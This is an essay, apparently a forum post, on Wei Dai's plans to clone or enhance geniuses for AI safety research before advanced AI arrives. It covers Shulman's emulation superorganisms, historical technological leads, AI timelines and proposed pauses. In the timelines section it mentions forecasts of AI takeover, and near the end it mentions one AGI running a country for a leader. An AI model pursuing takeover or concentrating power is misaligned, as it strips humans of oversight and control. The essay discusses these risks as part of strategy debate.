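Those growth rates are a problem for Wei Dai's argument. If the leading nation's economy doubled every month, a one-year lead would let it grow about 4,000-fold before its rival started. Factories and power stations would probably not keep up, but even a much smaller gain could turn a narrow lead into a large one without any intelligence explosion. After winning the race, the nation would still have to regulate its own firms to stop them from competing wages down to subsistence.

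### Shulman's superorganisms

Wei Dai took the "institutional controls" of MSI-2 from Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Shulman defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Much of a superorganism's advantage would come from copying and deleting its members freely. Operators could save an emulation when it is rested and focused, start a copy from that saved state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done, so no computer time goes to a tired or bored worker. Shulman guessed that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Operators could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best pupils as templates for the next generation, and delete the rest.

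The same techniques would produce loyalty. Operators could test copies with staged temptations, inspect their software, and then use only a saved state that had passed. Because experience might change a copy's values, each would work briefly before a fresh copy replaced it. Shulman thought some people would accept such a life. Someone who cares about psychological continuity might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out, since a nearly identical copy carries on. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts death.

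Shulman saw that these methods could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with billions of identical loyalists. A state could use them to enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The same methods could also help rival states keep treaties, because joint inspection teams could work in each other's territory and then return to an earlier saved version of themselves, forgetting any secrets they had seen. Wei Dai hoped for this kind of coordination, but they also strengthen the objection about totalitarianism.

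Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubted that so much loyalty would be worthwhile. The parts of an organism or firm share values much more than those of a nation or species, which suggests that keeping values aligned gets harder as groups grow. Copies that keep returning to one saved state cannot accumulate what they learn in different jobs, so a group of them would innovate less. Hanson thought that contracts and property rights would give emulations most of the same gains, though he expected copies of one highly trained worker to coordinate a bit better than strangers do.

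Neither of them was writing about biological clones. Nobody can restore a clone's opinions to an earlier state, so the first stage would lack the controls that make the second stage's loyalty plausible.

### How long do technological leads last?

*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014), a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports that in some historical cases the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Paul Christiano added there that a small group with better technology usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, so others overtake it unless its advantage is enormous. By UNESCO's count, the world had nearly eight million researchers in 2013, so a hundred thousand clones would each have to do the work of about 80 of them to match the total. Each clone could do far less and the group would still dominate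 one small field, such as emulation, at least until other countries moved people into it.

The atomic bomb is the obvious comparison. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the American project employed a thousandth of the country's population at its peak, and by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Even so, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Soviet spies in the American and British programmes had been very successful, and low-grade uranium ore was too common for anyone to control for long.

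The Americans also misjudged their lead. Five days before the Soviet test, a report by the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Its analysts repeated the estimate about three weeks after the test, as the National Security Archive recounts, because they did not yet know that it had happened. The next lead was shorter. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes CIA historians who put the first Soviet thermonuclear test nine months after the American one. (The Soviet device was a cruder design, and a true equivalent took until 1955.)

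Wei Dai's argument is stronger for clones than for bombs, because a country can steal a bomb design but would still have to wait about twenty years for its own clones to grow up. The lead would be about two decades if rivals noticed nothing until the first clones were adults, but only a year if they noticed the pregnancies and started a year later. The length of the lead thus depends mostly on secrecy, and a country could hardly hide thousands of surrogate mothers, followed by schools full of identical children.

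Rivals could also steal what the clones discovered. Suppose each of 10,000 adult clones has only a one in 100,000 chance each year of leaking the project's secrets, independently of the others. The chance that none of them leaks anything over ten years is about 37%. For 100,000 clones, it is about one in 20,000. In 1946, the real von Neumann and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who was spying for Moscow, filed a secret patent on igniting a hydrogen bomb.

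Some historical leads were much larger. JoshuaFox, a commenter on the same summary, pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires with a few hundred men each. Others replied that the Spaniards had many local allies and brought diseases to which the Aztecs and Incas had no immunity. The two sides had also developed separately for thousands of years, which is not true of any modern rivals.

Even a real lead becomes insurmountable only if the leader stops others from catching up. The commenter JoshuaFox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had the bomb. Another commenter, Lumifer, doubted this because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Wei Dai's post does not explain how the leading nation would restrain the others. A government that planned to use its clones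 to hold back its rivals would give them a strong reason to act before the clones grew up.

Rivals might respond with clones of their own, perhaps raised under worse conditions, or put the money into technology that pays off in less than twenty years. America's loss of its nuclear monopoly helped to prompt NSC 68, a 1950 American policy paper that called for massive military spending. An international project might avoid such a race, but the precedent is poor. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under a United Nations body. Inspectors could probably find a large cloning programme more easily than a secret laboratory. But a shared project would give no single nation a lead, and Wei Dai expected the prospect of a lead to interest a government in paying for the project.

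## Should smarter humans come before advanced AI, and is there time?

Wei Dai first proposed making more geniuses in a 2011 LessWrong post. They would grow up to research Friendly AI (FAI), rather than work on emulation like the clones in his 2012 proposal. Meanwhile, other people would try to hold back "all significant AI efforts" until the geniuses were ready. He suggested producing them by cloning or embryo selection, and also mentioned intelligence amplification (IA) through drugs, brain surgery or the enhancement of emulated minds.

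### Two thresholds

Wei Dai felt that people at their present level of intelligence had little chance of building FAI, even with unlimited money, and a high risk of building unfriendly AI by accident. One reason he gave was that people below some level of intelligence have almost no chance of building FAI, and present humans are probably below it. Humans seem "at best just barely smart enough" to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and it would be surprising if FAI required no more intelligence than that.

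Building friendly AI must take at least as much intelligence as building unfriendly AI, since anyone who can build a friendly superintelligence can build a superintelligence. But nobody knows how much more it takes. The claim that humans are barely clever enough to build unfriendly AI is also a guess. If they are comfortably clever enough to do that, they may be clever enough to build friendly AI too.

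One commenter objected that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and that knowledge accumulates, so the same species that invented windmills later invented space shuttles. Wei Dai agreed that his argument made more sense with a time limit. He set it at 100 years at most because he expected emulation or enhanced humans to bring about a Singularity by then anyway.

He also guessed that the risk of accidentally building unfriendly AI first rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls. He didn't explain why, but this pattern would make sense if the risk is the probability that the builders manage to make a superintelligence multiplied by the probability that it turns out unfriendly if they do. The invented figures below show how this works.

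| Builders | Chance they succeed | Chance the result is unfriendly | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not very able | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| Able | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Far more able | 90% | 10% | 9% |

If today's researchers are in the middle row, a large increase in ability would make them safer. A small increase might make things worse by improving their chance of success more than their judgement. This matters because the average clone might be no more able than people AI companies can already hire.

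### The case for building AI first

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued for the opposite order. He wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans turned up and built Friendly AI (FAI) before anyone else had the chance. If AI is much harder than enhancement, he reasoned, working on FAI in the meantime does no harm. But if AI is easier (if "building a 747 is naturally easier than inflating a bird"), waiting for enhancement could be fatal. He therefore thought that deliberately not working on FAI would help in only a small range of cases.

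Wei Dai pointed to a case that this reasoning missed. If unfriendly AI is about as hard as IA and FAI is much harder, then working on FAI does harm, because it takes resources away from IA and makes unfriendly AI more likely to come first. FAI researchers would leak ideas and code to less careful people, provoke competitors, and find it awkward to campaign against AI while building an AI. They might also build an unfriendly one.

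He suggested that they might study only subjects that would not help anyone build unfriendly AI, such as metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true). He considered decision theory, his own speciality, partly dangerous.

He also favored IA because friendly AI is at least as hard to build as unfriendly AI, so its builders start the race at a disadvantage. The difficulty of making smarter people has no logical connection with the difficulty of AI, so IA could turn out to be easier. That is true, but children take about twenty years to grow up, however easy it is to make them. Cloning and embryo selection can come first only if AI takes longer than that or somebody delays it.

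Someone asked why people of von Neumann's intelligence should find friendly AI any less difficult relative to unfriendly AI. Wei Dai replied that if even they could not attempt friendly AI safely, he would expect them to realise this and find a more indirect route, such as building MSI-2, provided they were no less rational than the people in the discussion.

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was not confident that rationality or philosophical skill improves with IQ above about 140. He thought that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they studied the right problems and had no race to worry about. If they failed, he expected the reason to be a lack of those two qualities. He had met too many brilliant people with terrible ideas about what a good AI would do.

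Muehlhauser worried most that IA would speed up economic growth and science as a whole. He leaned, with regret, towards thinking that FAI is more likely in a slower-growing world. IA could help FAI if FAI researchers alone had it, but he thought this would be very hard to arrange unless the technique also carried something like a 10% risk of cancer, so that only the most devoted would use it.

A commenter replied that the question should be how likely a team is to be right when it believes it has built Friendly AI, and whether a team with IQs above 200 would be right more often, rather than whether ordinary clever people could build it. This seems a better way to argue for intelligence amplification, since wrongly believing that an AI is safe could lead to human extinction.

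### Would geniuses hasten AI?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), set out both sides in two essays in 2025. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he argued that HIA would reduce the risk of extinction from AI. He began with the "reversal test", which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed for assessing arguments against enhancement. Few people think humanity would be safer if it were less intelligent, and it would be an odd coincidence if the present level were the safest, so an increase would probably help.

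He argued more specifically that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Researchers who want to build a dangerous AI can also learn from their failures, while those who need a safe one may not survive their first failure. He also thought that smarter AI researchers would see the danger more vividly, and that others would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people obviously smarter than themselves.

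*HIA and X-risk part 2* collects reasons to think the opposite, not all of which Benson-Tilsen believes. One is that smarter humans would most speed up research that depends on difficult ideas, such as basic AI research. They would speed up regulation less, because it depends more on explaining, persuading and negotiating. Another is that research on making AI safe is harder to divide among many people, and offers fewer chances to learn from experiments, than research on making it capable.

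Even speeding up AI and safety research equally might not help. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and a method for making it safe is fifteen. If geniuses double the pace of both, dangerous AI arrives in five years and the safety method in seven and a half. The dangerous AI still comes first, and governments have five fewer years to prevent it.

The reversal test does not answer this, because the worry is about which kind of work would gain most from the extra intelligence. Benson-Tilsen also assumed that anyone could use the technology, since he thought restricting it would be impractical and ethically fraught. Wei Dai's geniuses, by contrast, would be a selected group with a particular job, and if they did it, they would favour safety more than geniuses in general would. One commenter on the 2011 post remarked that getting them to do it "is itself an alignment problem".

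The behavior of very able people today is some evidence of what more of them would do. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's second essay estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145 and said that almost none of them were working to reduce the risk from AI, giving the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who wasn't. (The estimate assumes that IQ has the same distribution everywhere. Redoing it country by country gave about 7.5 million or fewer.) The commenter concluded that high intelligence does little for strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most. Someone replied that strategic competence requires both intelligence and other, unknown traits, so more intelligence would still help people who have those traits.

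Some exceptional mathematicians have gone to work for AI companies. Levent Alpöge, for example, was an Anthropic employee when he worked with the AI that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Von Neumann himself spent much of his last decade on computers, and money and interesting problems would presumably attract many of his clones to AI companies too, unless their upbringing prevented it.

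### From disagreement to a shared plan

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post known as "Death with Dignity", in which he wrote that humanity would probably not survive AI but should try to improve its odds anyway. A commenter quoted Wei Dai's 2011 plan and asked whether an organisation should put a lot of resources into it, guessing that this could raise the chance of survival by at least a few percentage points. One reply began "Sure, why not" and said the idea sounded dignified.

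One person suggested that AI safety organisations pay for IVF and embryo screening as a staff benefit. Another thought that lifting children out of poverty would yield the same gain in intelligence more cheaply and fairly, and doubted that any government would let people engineer children and raise them for safety work. The reply was that the engineered children could have a well-rounded education and choose which problems to work on. This is kinder than the indoctrination in the 2012 plan, but the children might not choose to work on AI safety.

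Yudkowsky has since come to support amplification. According to Benson-Tilsen's first essay, he suggests it as a main way out, perhaps the main one, once people have delayed AI for a time. This is more consistent with his 2008 argument than it looks, because he had warned against waiting for enhancement while others built AI, and that danger is smaller if the others have to wait too.

Wei Dai still favours much the same strategy. In a recent discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone described his "plan A" to him as an AI pause plus human intelligence enhancement. He did not correct this, and said what he would do without a pause. He has written elsewhere that a pause would give people time "to improve human intelligence/rationality/philosophy", and that some problems, such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power, probably need a pause of several decades. When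 others argued for saving a pause until AI is more useful for safety research, he asked why they assumed there could be only one.

He has also become more pessimistic about human judgement, writing that people are "really terrible at strategy (in addition to philosophy)". Without a pause, he would want strategic advice from AI, though he noted that it would be hard to know whether to trust it. His pessimism makes amplifying human intelligence seem more necessary, but also less certain to work if a higher IQ does little to improve strategy.

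### Twenty-one years

A child conceived in 2027 would turn 20 in about 2048. Von Neumann was unusually quick and published an important paper on set theory at 19, so expecting results at 20 is generous. Even if people had acted on the 2011 post at once, the oldest children would now be about 14.

Starting in 2027 is also unrealistic, because nobody can yet clone a person and embryo selection offers only small gains. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's second essay thought $200 million to $1 billion might make much stronger genetic enhancement technically possible within five to ten years. If that work began in 2027, the first children would turn 20 between about 2053 and 2058. Another commenter expected to need two generations and made an admittedly wild guess of fifty years. Brain implants or drugs for adults could in theory be faster, but nobody has shown that they can produce a comparable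 gain.

Many forecasters expect advanced AI to arrive before any clones could grow up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whom some LessWrong readers had wanted to clone, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many people are sceptical, but even if AI arrived ten years later than forecast, the clones would still be in school.

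Progress in mathematics, von Neumann's own subject, gives some idea of how fast AI is advancing. In mid-2025, AI systems matched the world's best school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad. About sixteen months later, AI solved the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the best systems superhuman at solving open problems and reports that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens within a few months. A clone conceived at the time of that Olympiad would not yet be a year old.

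The plan therefore depends on delaying AI for about two decades, and the delays so far are far shorter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

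A delay to one training run does not delay AI by the same amount, because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that researchers would lose little by continuing to use the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the clones would need a delay about fifty times as long as those 126 days.

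Only a deliberate and very long pause in AI development would leave enough time for smarter humans to come first. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement, and thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. Such an agreement would have to last. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a one in three chance of surviving 21 years; at 1% a year, the chance would be about four in five.

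Supporters of amplification accept that a pause comes first. *New cause area* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that "in the long run, you still need an out". It estimates that getting strong amplification in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce existential risk by about a percentage point, even if the median arrival time for AI is just under 15 years.

A simple model can check this. Suppose AI has the same chance of arriving in any year, with a median of 15 years. The chance that it has not arrived is then about 16% after 40 years and 10% after 50. The faster programme gains six points, so the enhanced people would need to prevent disaster about one time in six to save the claimed percentage point. With a median of four years, the gain is less than a tenth of a point, even if they always succeed. The case for amplification now therefore depends almost entirely on the possibility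 of a long pause or of the forecasts being badly wrong.

### Clones compared with AI systems

AI has meanwhile supplied the easy copying that Wei Dai wanted from MSI-2. A company can train a model once and run as many copies as its computers allow. *AGIs as collectives* notes that even the developers of a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have strong reasons to copy it and let the copies share what they learn. These copies need no childhood and do not regress to the mean. Operators can also start each one from the same saved state, as Shulman imagined doing with emulations.

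Wei Dai's 2012 argument about shared values fits AI copies better than clones. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), he argued that AGIs with the same goals could avoid much of the coordination cost that limits how large a company can usefully become. He thought that a country willing to put one AGI in control of everything, perhaps on behalf of a supreme leader, could outcompete countries that refused.

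An emulation of a person would start with that person's values, including the ones nobody knows how to write down, whereas developers have to train an AI to behave well and then try to find out what it has learned. Wei Dai relied on this difference in 2011, when he argued that if amplification went wrong, the resulting future would probably still reflect human values to some extent.

Human values don't guarantee safety, however. Around 1950 von Neumann reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. His clones could agree on something similar, and their agreement would make them more dangerous. Still, people have long experience of judging and restraining other people, and much less with AI.

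Enhanced humans might also have an advantage in philosophy and long-term strategy. Wei Dai has warned that AI could be especially weak in these subjects, because training requires either enormous amounts of data or quick feedback, and both are scarce there. But he has also suggested that AI might speed up progress in them more than in science, since philosophers and strategists don't have to wait for experiments.
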